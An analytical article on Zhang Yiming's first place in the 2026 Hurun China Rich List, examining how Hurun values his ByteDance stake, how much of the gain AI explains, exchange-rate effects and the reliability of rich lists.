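# Zhang Yiming at the top of the 2026 Hurun China Rich List, and how much of the wealth came from AI

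## Zhang Yiming, ByteDance and the list of October 2026

The Hurun Research Institute publishes the Hurun China Rich List, which ranks the richest people in Greater China (the mainland, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan), every year. It released the 2026 edition on 27 October. Zhang Yiming, the 43-year-old founder of the technology company ByteDance, ranked first with an estimated 670 billion yuan (about $100 billion), the largest fortune ever to top the list. Zhang's fortune had grown by 200 billion yuan, or 43%, in a year, and Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, attributed almost all of that growth to artificial intelligence.

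Zhong Shanshan, founder of the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring, came second with 410 billion yuan, 120 billion less than the year before. Yicai's *ByteDance's Zhang Regains Crown as China's Richest Man on Hurun List* (2026) attributed the loss to a fall in the share price of another of Zhong's companies, Wantai Biological Pharmacy. Robin Zeng, founder of the battery maker CATL, came third with 385 billion yuan, up 55 billion, according to 凤凰网's *胡润百富榜：张一鸣登顶中国首富，梁文锋新晋第七* (2026).

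Hurun found a record 1,529 people with more than 5 billion yuan each and put their combined wealth at 32 trillion yuan. That total was 2.1 trillion yuan (7%) higher than in 2025, and Zhang's gain equals nearly a tenth of the increase. Nearly two thirds of the people on the 2025 list, however, got no richer. Hurun's Chinese release, which the Fujian news site 东南网 printed as *6700亿元！张一鸣再次成为中国首富，刷新中国首富财富纪录* (2026), counts 785 people whose wealth grew, including 263 newcomers, and 911 whose wealth fell or stayed the same, including 167 who dropped off the list.

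### Hurun and Rupert Hoogewerf

Hurun is Hoogewerf's Chinese name. China Speakers Bureau's *Rupert Hoogewerf* describes him as chairman and chief researcher of a Shanghai-based research, media and investments group. The first China list came out in 1999, and the 2026 edition is the 28th. The Hurun Research Institute also ranks philanthropists, schools, art and start-ups, and publishes a separate list of the world's richest people.

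Hurun added people from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan to the list only in 2021. In *New list of richest people in China*, Barrett (2021) attributed about a third of that year's growth in the list to the addition. Families and couples share a single place. Of the 1,529 people on the 2026 list, 1,282 live on the mainland, 217 in Hong Kong or Taiwan, and 30 elsewhere.

All the 2026 figures are as of 1 September. 凤凰网 reported that Hurun believes Zhang's wealth grew further between then and publication, but the 670 billion yuan figure excludes that growth. Hurun checks its information with entrepreneurs, regulators and industry experts, and acknowledges that its method has limits.

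### Zhang and his company

Zhang studied at Nankai University in Tianjin, where he built websites and repaired other students' computers for extra money. He then worked on a search engine for air tickets and on a microblogging platform, and spent six months at Microsoft. He had little to do there, and later recalled that he "read books for half a day and worked for half a day". Zhang started ByteDance in 2012 in a four-bedroom apartment in Beijing (Rogelberg, 2024, *TikTok's founder is now China's richest person*). The company's first big product was Toutiao, an app that gathers news from many sources. By 2014 it had 220 million users, 20 million of whom used it daily.

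ByteDance moved into short video two years later. It runs Douyin in China and a sister app, TikTok, abroad, which became a worldwide hit during the pandemic. These apps and Toutiao made the company large well before it had an AI assistant. They are still growing. The commentary *张一鸣再成首富背后，是中国互联网进入“字节时间”* (巴, 2026) cites a report by the bank Nomura, which found that ByteDance's products took 40% of the time people in China spent on the 50 biggest apps, against 29.1% for its rival Tencent. In July 2026, people spent more time on Douyin than on Tencent's WeChat for the first time. Hongguo, a ByteDance app for very short television dramas, had 168 million daily users that month, about twice as many as a year earlier.

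The AI side of the business is newer. Its best-known product is Doubao, China's most used AI assistant, which has been available for a little over three years. A research team named Seed builds the AI models. ByteDance also has a cloud-computing unit that serves other companies, and office software called Lark. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* that the company began folding Lark into Doubao and the cloud unit in July 2026.

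Zhang no longer runs the company day to day. He stepped down as chief executive and chair in 2021, when the Chinese government was tightening its control over large technology firms, and kept about a fifth of the shares. How far he withdrew is less clear. Later in 2021, Osawa reported that Zhang still oversaw the company (*Zhang Yiming Still Oversees ByteDance, Despite Stepping Back*). Zhang began to reappear in public in early 2025, and Amanda Liang connected his return with the company's AI plans (*ByteDance founder breaks silence with a return tied to AI strategy*).

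The most specific report of Zhang's influence concerns a meeting of the Seed team in July 2026. He told the researchers that ByteDance would not rely on distillation to improve its models, according to two employees who spoke to the news site The Information and were cited in TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance's Seed Team Won't Rely on AI Distillation* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on the output of a stronger one, which saves a great deal of time and computing. A Chinese summary of the report, *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (杨, 2026), adds that Zhang had seldom spoken at Seed meetings before. On 6 August the chief executive, Liang Rubo, repeated the policy to the whole staff, saying that ByteDance would develop its own models and accept being behind for a while, according to *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (吕, 2026).

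Employees told The Information that the policy was one reason ByteDance's language models trailed those of other Chinese laboratories. So if investors paid more for ByteDance because of AI, they probably didn't do so because they thought it had the best language model in China. They may have been paying for Doubao's huge audience or the company's video-generation model (which Liang Rubo called state of the art), or because they expected Seed to catch up.

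### Four lists, two men

Zhang and Zhong Shanshan held the top two places in all four editions below. The 2025 dollar figures are converted from yuan at the rate Yicai used that October.

| List | Zhang's place | Zhang's fortune | Zhong's place | Zhong's fortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2nd | $52.8 billion | 1st | $60.5 billion |
| 2024 | 1st | $49.3 billion | 2nd | $47.9 billion |
| 2025 | 2nd | $66 billion (470 billion yuan) | 1st | $75 billion (530 billion yuan) |
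| 2026 | 1st | $100 billion (670 billion yuan) | 2nd | $61 billion (410 billion yuan) |

In 2021, after Zhang's wealth had tripled in a year, Hoogewerf said he could be China's richest person by the next list. Zhang reached the top three years later, with less money than when he had come second, because others had lost more. ABC News' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming tops China's rich list* (2024) quoted Hoogewerf as saying that the list had shrunk for a third year running, which had never happened before. In 2025 Zhang gained 120 billion yuan but fell to second because Zhong gained 190 billion.

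Zhang would have ranked ahead of Zhong in 2026 even if his fortune had not grown, because his 470 billion yuan from the year before was more than Zhong's 410 billion. He owes first place to Zhong's losses as much as to his own gain, and AI can explain at most the size of his fortune.

The usual explanation for Zhang's wealth has changed too. In 2024 Rogelberg credited the popularity of TikTok. A year later Xu (2025), in *Bottled Water Tycoon Zhong Shanshan Overtakes Zhang Yiming*, attributed ByteDance's higher valuation to its advances in AI, and in 2026 that became the headline. 巴 goes further, describing a historical sequence in which the source of China's largest fortune moved from trade to the internet, property and consumer goods, and now, with Zhang, to AI. But Zhang also topped the list in 2024, with a stake in the same company.

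### What it means to own a fifth of ByteDance

Zhang owns a little over 20% of ByteDance, and nearly all his wealth lies in that stake. Hurun valued the company at 3.3 trillion yuan (about $495 billion). A fifth of that is 660 billion yuan, which is consistent with his published wealth of 670 billion.

ByteDance's 3.3 trillion yuan valuation is hard to check because the company is unlisted, which means that its shares do not trade on a public stock exchange. Hoogewerf put Tencent, which is listed, at almost the same value, 3.2 trillion yuan, and anyone can check that figure on any trading day by multiplying the share price by the number of shares. ByteDance has no daily share price, so an estimator has to choose among occasional private sales between investors, the company's offers to buy back shares from its staff, and comparisons with similar listed firms. The estimator then applies the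 chosen price to every share, including the great majority that nobody has tried to sell.

To spend this fortune, Zhang would have to find buyers for his shares, and he would probably have to accept a lower price if he tried to sell a fifth of the company at once. His wealth can also rise by billions of yuan when someone else pays more for a few shares, even though he receives no money.

Each 100 billion yuan change in ByteDance's valuation changes Zhang's fortune by about 20 billion. Zhong would overtake him only if ByteDance were really worth about 2 trillion yuan, nearly 40% below Hurun's figure. Zhang's 200 billion yuan gain is much more sensitive to errors in the valuation, because it is the difference between two estimates. If Hurun's 2026 valuation were only 10% too high, and the 2025 one correct, nearly a third of the gain would disappear.

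### The claim about AI

In an English statement, Hoogewerf said Zhang had $100 billion, up 43%, "almost all of it on the back of AI", according to an Associated Press report that Fortune (2026) carried. He also said that Doubao was China's most used AI assistant, and that AI was the biggest single source of wealth on the list, with about 160 people, one in ten, now making their money from AI.

The "it" in Hoogewerf's claim must mean the year's rise, though grammatically it could also mean the whole $100 billion. ByteDance was already worth some $225 billion in 2024, and analysts at Wedbush Securities attributed about $100 billion of this to TikTok alone. If Zhang's share of the company stayed the same, his extra 200 billion yuan implies that ByteDance's estimated value rose by about a trillion yuan, and Hoogewerf is claiming that AI accounts for nearly all of that rise.

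Hoogewerf's Chinese statement, which 巴 quotes, is more careful. In it, he says that almost all of Zhang's wealth comes from ByteDance, and he credits Douyin, TikTok and Doubao together with making it one of the world's most valuable technology companies. He adds that progress in AI led the market to reassess the company, and that its valuation kept climbing. He doesn't say how much of the rise AI explains, so his statement is consistent with AI explaining half of it.

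Two other estimates from 2026 also made Zhang the richest person in China, but they differed on the size of his fortune. The Standard's *Elon Musk secures worlds richest title in Hurun Global Rich List 2026* (2026) reported that Hurun's own global list, which valued fortunes in mid-January, gave him $79 billion. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tops Forbes China Rich List as AI newcomer debuts* (2026) gave Forbes's figure for the same month as $69.3 billion. The gap of nearly $10 billion is about a third of the gain that Hurun reported in October.

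Even if the sum is correct, it does not show that AI caused the rise. That would require knowing that ByteDance without an AI business would still be worth about what it was in 2025, which nobody can observe. Other changes could also have raised the valuation. People spent more time on Douyin, Hongguo doubled its audience, and TikTok moved into a joint-venture structure. In late 2024 TikTok faced a ban in the United States unless ByteDance sold it, and investors may pay more for the business now that they no longer expect to lose it. Doubao grew while the valuation climbed, which is consistent with Hoogewerf's explanation but also with AI causing only part of the rise.

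Hoogewerf also said that entrepreneurs in AI, semiconductors and robotics had surged ahead while those in consumer goods, property and traditional manufacturing had lost wealth, and he called this "a two-speed economy". His figures show this split among the rich, but it is doubtful that it holds for the economy. Hurun mostly adds up the value of company shares, and share prices can move a long way without a matching change in output or wages. The combined wealth of the people on the 2025 list, for example, rose by 42% in a year when China's economy grew by 5%. Hoogewerf said this was mainly because the stock markets in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong had risen by 40 to 50%.

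## How Hurun estimates a fortune, and how reliable such lists are

Hurun's researchers begin by setting a snapshot date and a minimum fortune. For the 2026 list, these were 1 September and 5 billion yuan, which the Hurun Research Institute converts to $740 million. They then establish what each person owned and what it was worth on that day. Hurun described this method in the release for its 2024 list, and the figures it has given for 2026 are consistent with it.

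### From shareholdings to a ranking

Shares in a listed company are easy to value, but the result can depend heavily on the date chosen. Hurun (2024) counted three different richest people in China during 2024. Zhong Shanshan led at the start of the year, and Colin Huang, founder of the shopping company Pinduoduo, led in the middle. By the snapshot date of 30 August, Huang had dropped to fourth and Zhang was first.

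Hurun values an unlisted company by comparing it with similar listed ones, using the industry's usual price/earnings ratio, which is a company's value divided by its yearly profit. If an unlisted company earns 100 billion yuan a year and its listed rivals trade at 20 times their profits, this method values it at 2 trillion yuan. If investors become more hopeful about the industry and the rivals rise to 25 times profits, the company's estimated value rises to 2.5 trillion yuan. Someone who owns a fifth of it is then 100 billion yuan richer on paper, even though the company earned no more than before.

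This doesn't work for companies without profits, which include many AI start-ups. An estimator can instead use the price investors paid in the latest funding round, or leave the owner out. Hurun left Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI laboratory DeepSeek, off the 2025 list, mainly because he had said he would not commercialise his work. In 2026, after DeepSeek's valuation had passed $50 billion, Hurun ranked him seventh with 280 billion yuan, as 东南网 reported. DeepSeek was presumably worth something in September 2025 too, but Hurun's total for that year includes nothing for Liang's share. His addition therefore accounts for about 13% of the 2.1 trillion yuan increase in the list's combined wealth.

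Counting couples and families as one entry also affects the ranking. Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei, the married couple behind the industrial group Hengli, came sixth in 2026 with 302 billion yuan. If each owned half, neither would reach the 205 billion yuan needed to enter the top ten. Hurun does divide family money for its separate list of the richest women, where it can tell who owns what.

Hurun checks with entrepreneurs, but this offers limited reassurance because some would like a higher number and others would rather not appear at all. The researchers also ask local governments, journalists and bankers, and consult their own records from earlier years.

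Hurun calls valuing China's richest "as much an art as it is a science" and admits that it misses people, many of whom go to great lengths to hide their wealth. In 2024 it named three who perhaps belonged on the list: Zhang Ruimin of the appliance maker Haier, Peter Ma of the insurer Ping An, and Sun Yafang of Huawei. Hurun could not find reliable data on them because employee shareholding schemes conceal what they own.

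Hurun also said that it was missing some ByteDance shareholders, and that owning as little as 0.1% of a company like that might be enough for a place on the list. In 2024, 0.1% of ByteDance was not enough, as it was worth roughly $225 million and the cut-off was $700 million. At the 2026 valuation, though, a 0.15% stake is worth 5 billion yuan. Early employees and investors with that much could easily be missing from the list, so it may understate the wealth that came from ByteDance's rise even if it is right about Zhang.

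The list is also a commercial product. A liquor brand sponsored the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Hurun said its own brand drew 8 billion views in 2023. A record fortune is good publicity, which is a reason to check the headline numbers but not evidence that Hurun distorts them.

### The sum behind 670 billion yuan

Yicai gave Zhang's stake only as "more than 20%". At Hurun's valuation of ByteDance, the published total fits a stake of 20.3%:

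3.3 trillion yuan × 20.3% = 670 billion yuan

The 20.3% stake is calculated backwards from Zhang's estimated fortune, assuming he owns nothing else of note. Each percentage point of the company is worth 33 billion yuan, so a 21% stake would be worth 693 billion. Such differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the company's price.

It isn't clear how Hurun arrived at 3.3 trillion yuan. It may have applied an earnings multiple, as its 2024 method implies, or relied on recent sales of ByteDance shares. The figure is close to Tencent's value, which could be a coincidence or a sign that Hurun used Tencent as a benchmark. The method matters for judging how much of Zhang's gain came from AI, because if Hurun used a multiple taken from other companies, part of the gain reflects investors' views of those companies and only indirectly their views of ByteDance.

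Hurun's calculation values ByteDance as a whole and does not divide that value between Douyin, TikTok, Doubao and its other businesses, so Hoogewerf's statement that almost all the gain came from AI is his interpretation. In 2024, when Doubao was about a year old, Hurun instead pointed to ByteDance's revenue of $110 billion and TikTok's nearly 200 million American users, and Hoogewerf said that there were "no significant AI entrepreneurs on the list yet".

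### Yuan and dollars

Zhang's fortune rose 43% in yuan but by about half in dollars, because the yuan gained 5 or 6% against the dollar between the two editions. In 2025 Xu converted Zhang's 470 billion yuan to $66.3 billion, at about 7.09 yuan to the dollar. A year later Yicai converted 670 billion yuan to $100.5 billion, at 6.67 yuan to the dollar, which is a rise of 52%. Hurun used rounder rates for its cut-off of 5 billion yuan, equating it with $700 million in 2025 and $740 million in 2026, and those rates give a rise of 51%.

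The widely repeated line that Zhang had "$100 billion, up 43%" combines a dollar amount with a growth rate in yuan. Working backwards from it gives $70 billion for 2025, nearly $4 billion too much. The same mismatch exaggerates Zhong's loss in dollars, which was only about 18%, compared with 23% in yuan. The combined wealth of everyone on the list grew 7% in yuan and nearly 14% in dollars.

The better rate to use depends on how people price ByteDance. Investors usually quote its value in dollars, and if Hurun started from a dollar valuation, the 43% yuan figure understates how much the company's value rose. If Hurun started from the earnings multiples of Chinese companies, the yuan figure fits better.

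Exchange rates also explain why news reports disagreed about the size of the fortune. EconoTimes' *Zhang Yiming Tops Hurun's 2026 China Rich List at US$99.7 Billion* (2026) used a rate equivalent to 6.72 yuan to the dollar, slightly different from Yicai's. Other reports gave $94 billion, which is 670 billion yuan converted at about 7.1, the rate Hurun used in 2024. All of these figures come from the same estimate, but the lowest uses an outdated exchange rate.

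### Is 1,529 people a record?

Hurun counted a record 1,529 people with more than 5 billion yuan in 2026, 4% more than the previous peak of 1,465 in 2021. Most of the recent growth was recovery, as the number had fallen to 1,094 by 2024 before jumping to 1,434 in 2025.

Hurun has published longer lists than the 2026 one. The 2021 list had 2,918 names because the cut-off was only 2 billion yuan, according to Caproasia's *Hurun China Rich List 2021* (2021). Hurun's *LEXUS - Hurun China Rich List 2019* (2019), with the same cut-off, counted 1,819 people, also more than in 2026, even though it did not yet cover Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. (Its snapshot date, 15 August, was different too.) Comparing the lengths of lists from different years is therefore of little use unless the cut-off was the same.

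The 2026 list includes a record number of people worth at least 5 billion yuan, but not a record number of dollar billionaires. The Associated Press, in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming reclaims top spot in China's rich list* (2026), reported 1,176 dollar billionaires, slightly fewer than the 1,185 of 2021.

The exchange rate probably accounts for that. A billion dollars was about 6.45 billion yuan in 2021 and about 6.7 billion in 2026, so a person needed more yuan to qualify in 2026. Hurun counts 353 people between 5 billion yuan and the dollar-billionaire line. If their numbers thin out towards the top, as large fortunes usually do, roughly 40 of them have between 6.45 and 6.7 billion yuan and would have qualified at the 2021 exchange rate. Adding them brings the total to around 1,220, which would also be a record.

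The number of dollar billionaires rose by 155 from 2025, partly because the yuan strengthened. The whole list grew by only 95 people. Some of those 155 became much richer, but others already had close to 7 billion yuan and became dollar billionaires when the threshold fell from about 7.1 billion yuan to 6.7 billion. By the same rough method, the stronger yuan accounts for about a third of the increase.

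The Associated Press also reported that China had 176 more dollar billionaires than the United States, which implies an American total of 1,000. The American figure probably comes from Hurun's global list, for which Hurun valued fortunes on 15 January 2026. If so, the comparison uses Chinese fortunes from September and American ones from seven and a half months earlier, and it omits any Americans who became billionaires in between.

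"China" also means Greater China here. About 84% of the people on the list live on the mainland. If the same share of the dollar billionaires live there, they number about 990, no more than the American total. China's lead over the United States may therefore depend entirely on billionaires in Hong Kong and Taiwan and a few living abroad.

### Other estimates of Zhang's fortune

Several organisations value Zhang's stake, and their estimates for similar dates suggest how large the errors might be. The table's January 2025 figure is derived from the 32% growth that The Standard reported for Zhang on Hurun's next global list. Zhitong Finance's *The 2025 New Wealth Creation List is released* (2025) reports the June 2025 figure, which comes from *New Fortune*, a Chinese magazine with its own annual ranking.

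| Date | Estimate by | Zhang's fortune |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Hurun | $49 billion |
| January 2025 | Hurun | about $60 billion |
| June 2025 | *New Fortune* | about $68 billion (482 billion yuan) |
| September 2025 | Hurun | $66 billion (470 billion yuan) |
| January 2026 | Forbes | $69 billion |
| January 2026 | Hurun | $79 billion |
| September 2026 | Hurun | $100 billion (670 billion yuan) |

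Hurun's and *New Fortune*'s estimates of Zhang's fortune were within 3% of each other in mid-2025. In January 2026 Hurun's estimate was 14% above Forbes's. If Hurun and Forbes both assumed that Zhang owned 20.3% of ByteDance, Forbes valued the company at about $341 billion and Hurun at $389 billion. They may also have assumed different stakes, or Forbes may have applied a discount because the shares are hard to sell.

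Close agreement between rich lists is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because estimators who read the same reports about the same few share sales will arrive at similar numbers, and will all be wrong if those sales were unrepresentative. Bloomberg updates its index of billionaires every trading day, but ByteDance has no daily share price for it to use.

A 14% disagreement is enough to make the earlier rankings doubtful, because Zhang led Zhong by only 3% in 2024 and Zhong led Zhang by 13% in 2025. *New Fortune* had put Zhang first only four months before Hurun put him second. Zhang would still rank first in 2026 despite an error of that size, but if the 2026 estimate alone were 14% too high, his gain would fall from 200 billion yuan to about 118 billion.

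Hurun's own estimates at least suggest that the rise was steady. They increased at every date in the table, by $13 billion between September 2025 and January 2026 and by about another $21 billion by September 2026, so the growth since 2025 didn't come from one sudden revaluation just before the October list. The rise also began before the year for which Hoogewerf credited AI. Hurun's estimate for September 2025 was already a third higher than its estimate for August 2024.

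Lists differ far more about people who are less prominent than Zhang. *New Fortune* ranked 500 people in June 2025, and the last of them had 6.6 billion yuan. That September, Hurun counted 1,021 dollar billionaires, about twice as many people, even though its threshold was higher, at 7.1 billion yuan. The two lists were not measuring quite the same thing, because share prices were rising that year and *New Fortune* counts only shareholdings. Still, totals such as the number of billionaires clearly depend on who compiles the list and how widely they search.

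### Rich lists and tax returns

US estate tax returns provide a better test of a rich list than comparison with rival lists, because when a very rich American dies, executors with access to the person's accounts have to report what the person owned. *A Comparison of Wealth Estimates for America's Wealthiest Decedents* (2010), by Brian Raub, Barry Johnson and Joseph Newcomb of the US tax authority, used these returns to check the Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans. It compared Forbes's estimates for people who had appeared on the list with the tax returns filed after their deaths. On average, the wealth on the returns was only about half of what Forbes had estimated.

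Forbes was not necessarily wrong by a factor of two, because executors have good reason to value an estate as low as the law allows and can claim discounts for shares that would be hard to sell. Money already given away or placed in certain trusts may not appear on the return at all. But journalists seldom see private debts, and they may credit one person with a whole family's wealth. The true value probably lies between the two figures.

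The two approaches differ most on large blocks of unlisted shares like Zhang's. A tax valuer would probably discount his stake heavily because it is hard to sell. A 25% discount would leave him with about 500 billion yuan and still in first place, but a 50% discount would leave him with 335 billion, behind both Zhong and Robin Zeng, whose companies are listed and leave less room for such a discount. Applying the same percentage discount in both years would not change his growth rate, but it would reduce his gain in yuan proportionally.

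Nobody can repeat the American test for the great majority of people on Hurun's list, because they live in mainland China, which has no estate tax.

### Reasons to hide wealth

Some rich people in China would rather not be on the list, and a working paper by He, Rui and Xiao may help explain why. *The Price of Being a Billionaire in China* studied what happened to 117 listed companies after their owners appeared in Hurun's top 50 at some point from 1999 to 2007, according to The Korea Times (2012). Investors and the government reacted badly, and the companies' market values dropped over the next three years, according to Outlook Business' *A rich man's world?*

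*“贴金”还是“添堵”？* (roughly, "An honour or a nuisance?"), an unsigned Chinese draft with almost the same design, gives details for 118 companies. It measures how share prices moved around the day an owner first appeared on the list, after subtracting the movement expected from the market as a whole. Shares of the 60 companies listed on the mainland lost 1.7% over three trading days and 2.6% over ten. The 46 companies listed in Hong Kong showed no clear effect, and the 12 listed in the United States gained. The draft attributes the difference to culture, above all to mainland resentment of the rich, but 12 companies are very few to support a conclusion about American investors.

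The draft also compares the three years before an owner's first appearance with the three years after it. The ratio of the companies' market value plus debts to their assets fell from 3.2 to 2.3. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to enter a rich list after their shares have soared, and such shares often come down again. The researchers allowed for each company's size, debt and sales growth, but this does not remove the problem.

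About 17% of the listed entrepreneurs were later investigated, arrested or prosecuted, compared with 5% of the people who controlled other private companies. The researchers identified these cases by searching Google and Baidu for each person's name with words such as "arrested". This method will find more cases among famous people, whose troubles make the news, so the real gap may be smaller.

Companies also seem to have responded by making themselves look less profitable. After an owner first appeared on the list, the company reported lower profits than the researchers expected from its cash flows and from similar companies. This makes little difference to Hurun's estimate for a listed company, because Hurun can use the share price, but it could matter a great deal for an unlisted one. If Hurun values a company at 20 times its profit, every yuan of profit the owner conceals lowers the estimate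 by 20 yuan. The study covered only listed companies, but owners of unlisted ones have the same motive and fewer outsiders reading their accounts.

*Paragon or pariah?*, a later journal article by Firth, He and colleagues (2014), reached similar conclusions. It found that share prices fell, government subsidies shrank and investigations became more likely after an entrepreneur appeared on Hurun's list. The effects were strongest in industries where profits depend on official favour, and weaker for entrepreneurs who gave to charity.

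The 1999–2007 lists are old, and attitudes may have changed since. But if owners still hide wealth, Hurun's totals are probably too low, and more so in some industries than in others, which could distort its comparison of rising technology fortunes with falling property ones. This matters much less for Zhang's entry, because his stake of about a fifth of ByteDance is public knowledge.

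## What has been paid for ByteDance shares

Because the size of Zhang's stake is well known, most of the doubt about his fortune concerns the price of a ByteDance share. On 1 September 2026, Hurun's snapshot date, the company's own price for shares held by its staff was $229.50. Investors selling to one another had recently asked about $360. Hurun's valuation of $495 billion works out at about $299, between the two. (The conversions here assume about 1.66 billion shares, the number implied by ByteDance's equation of $241.35 a share with about $400 billion.)

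### Buybacks, secondary sales and fund values

ByteDance pays its staff partly in shares and regularly offers to buy some back at a price it sets. It raised that price twice in 2026, from $200.41 to $229.50 in April and then to $241.35 on 2 September, the day after Hurun's snapshot date, according to 新浪科技's *字节上调期权价格 涨幅约5%* (2026).

In October, ByteDance began buying back shares from staff at the new price. 凤凰网 reported that staff could sell half of the shares from their hiring package once the shares vested (became theirs), and another 10% each year after. For performance awards made since the start of 2026, the limit was 55%, rising by 15 percentage points a year. People who had recently left because of a reorganisation got the full price, which suggests other leavers may get less.

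ByteDance described the offer as voluntary and intended for staff who needed cash. Those who accept it would rather have money now than wait, but they don't necessarily consider $241.35 a fair price. They can't bargain, and they need the company's approval to sell to anyone else, according to *ByteDance Stock*, a web page from Nasdaq Private Market, which arranges sales of unlisted shares.

In a secondary sale, the buyer and seller agree on the price. In November 2025 the venture firm Capital Today outbid several rivals for a block of shares owned by Bank of China Group Investment. The block had been priced at about $200 million, based on a company valuation of $360 billion, but the bidding raised the valuation to $480 billion, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance's Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025). The auction is good evidence of what the keenest buyer will pay, but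 the block was less than 0.06% of the company, and anyone selling a much larger one would also have to attract less enthusiastic buyers.

Funds that own ByteDance shares have to value them even when nobody is trading. Investors also look at the values reported by BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, according to 虎嗅网's *字节跳动估值攀升至928亿美元 创始人张一鸣登顶中国首富* (2026). The article's title mistakenly gives Zhang's fortune as the value of the company. The funds' valuations can cover large holdings, but they are judgements, and nobody has to buy shares at those values.

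In February 2026 the investment firm General Atlantic was trying to sell part of its ByteDance stake at a price that valued the company at $550 billion. The firm already used that valuation internally, and a person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that it made sense for the firm to expect no less from a buyer.

HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China, owns just over 11% of ByteDance. In January 2026 it was planning to move part of this stake to a "continuation fund" in a deal valuing ByteDance at $350 billion to $370 billion, according to PE Insights' *HSG plans continuation fund valuing ByteDance at up to $370bn*. Private equity funds usually have to return their investors' money after 10 to 12 years, and a manager who wants to keep a holding for longer can sell it to a new fund under the same management. The manager is then on both sides of the deal, and PwC's *Continuation Funds in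 Private Equity* (2026) warns of a growing risk of disputes over the price.

That was a month before General Atlantic sought to sell shares at a $550 billion valuation. ION Analytics reported that the leaders of both firms, Neil Shen of HSG and William Ford of General Atlantic, sit on ByteDance's five-member board. Two investors with unusually good access to the company were using valuations about 50% apart.

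### ByteDance's valuation since 2021

ByteDance was worth $400 billion before it had an AI assistant. Its valuation approached that level in April 2021, when investors were discussing a possible listing of Douyin, according to DigitalToday. Some private deals valued the company above $400 billion before the Chinese government stepped up its crackdown on technology companies in July. Afterwards, a Middle Eastern billionaire's family office bought shares at a valuation of $320 billion and a hedge fund bought some at $350 billion, Osawa reported in *ByteDance's Stock Value Falls by 20% in Secondary Sale After China Crackdown*.

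The company's buyback price was much lower by late 2023, and Fortune (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported its recovery. Private investors again valued ByteDance at $400 billion by the second quarter of 2025, according to KrASIA's *General Atlantic sells ByteDance stake*. The two most recent values in the table come from 新浪财经's *知情人士：银团同意向字节跳动提供296亿美元贷款用于经营* (2026) and The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026), and the July 2026 value comes from Caproasia (2026).

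| Date | Valuation | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | over $400 billion | secondary sales | Osawa |
| Later in 2021 | $320 billion and $350 billion | secondary sales | Osawa |
| October 2023 | almost $225 billion | buyback from staff | Fortune |
| December 2023 | $268 billion | buyback | Fortune |
| November 2024 | about $300 billion | buyback | Fortune |
| April–June 2025 | about $400 billion | private-market valuation | KrASIA |
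| 2025 | over $330 billion | buyback from staff | Reuters |
| November 2025 | $480 billion | secondary sale by auction | Bloomberg |
| December 2025 | $500 billion | private-market valuation | KrASIA |
| January 2026 | $350–370 billion | planned continuation fund (HSG) | PE Insights |
| February 2026 | $550 billion | proposed secondary sale (General Atlantic) | Reuters |
| April 2026 | over $600 billion | secondary sale under negotiation | DigitalToday |
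| April 2026 | about $380 billion | staff price of $229.50 | 新浪科技 |
| July 2026 | $600 billion | continuation fund (Primavera Capital) | Caproasia |
| September 2026 | over $400 billion | staff price of $241.35 | 新浪财经 |
| November 2026 | about $400 billion | buyback from investors | The Business Times |

The values look erratic in date order because the table mixes different types of price. ByteDance's own price has risen steadily since 2023, never by more than a fifth at a time. Prices between investors have moved more, falling by about 20% within months in 2021 and rising by about half between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

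Hurun does not always publish a ByteDance valuation with its estimates of Zhang's wealth, but dividing his fortune by 20.3%, the stake implied by the 2026 list, gives an approximate valuation.

| Hurun's date | Implied valuation | ByteDance's own price | Price between investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about $330 billion | over $330 billion | about $400 billion |
| January 2026 | about $390 billion | over $330 billion | $480–500 billion |
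| September 2026 | $495 billion | about $380 billion | about $600 billion |

Hurun's 2025 valuation was almost the same as the buyback price, but its 2026 valuation was 30% higher than the staff price on the snapshot date. If Hurun relied on the buyback price in 2025 and gave more weight to secondary sales in 2026, part of Zhang's 43% gain came from the change in method.

But Hurun may simply have followed the secondary market at a discount. On all three dates, its valuation was about four-fifths of what investors were asking or paying one another. If it did follow that market, the 52% rise in Zhang's fortune fairly reflects the rise in secondary-market prices, which was about 50% in dollars. Three dates are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the discount could be a coincidence if Hurun valued ByteDance by comparing it with listed companies.

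Bloomberg applies a discount when it estimates Zhang's wealth. 虎嗅网 reported that by June 2026 Bloomberg had cut the discount from 25% to 10%, because TikTok's position in the United States had become less uncertain, and that its estimate of his fortune had risen to $92.8 billion. Counting 90% of a price instead of 75% makes a fortune 20% larger at the same price. About $15 billion of Bloomberg's estimate therefore came from its view of the risk to TikTok and had nothing to do with AI.

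Hurun may have made a similar adjustment. General Atlantic's $550 billion less 10% is exactly $495 billion, although that may well be a coincidence.

### The buyback of November 2026

Two weeks after Hurun published its list, The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* broke the news of a letter in which ByteDance offered to buy back up to $6 billion of shares from its investors at $241.35 each. The offer valued the company at about $400 billion. The price was the same as the one for staff in October, and 20% above the $200.41 of the previous buyback a year earlier. The full $6 billion would buy about 25 million shares, or 1.5% of the company.

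The letter came with a proposal to postpone the deadline by which ByteDance must either list its shares or give outside shareholders the right to sell back their entire stakes. This could matter more to investors than the buyback. The Business Times reported that the company wanted to postpone the deadline by four years, to 11 December 2030, so the existing one falls in December 2026. Institutional investors own about 60% of ByteDance. Buying all of them out at $241.35 a share would cost $240 billion, 40 times the maximum size of the buyback.

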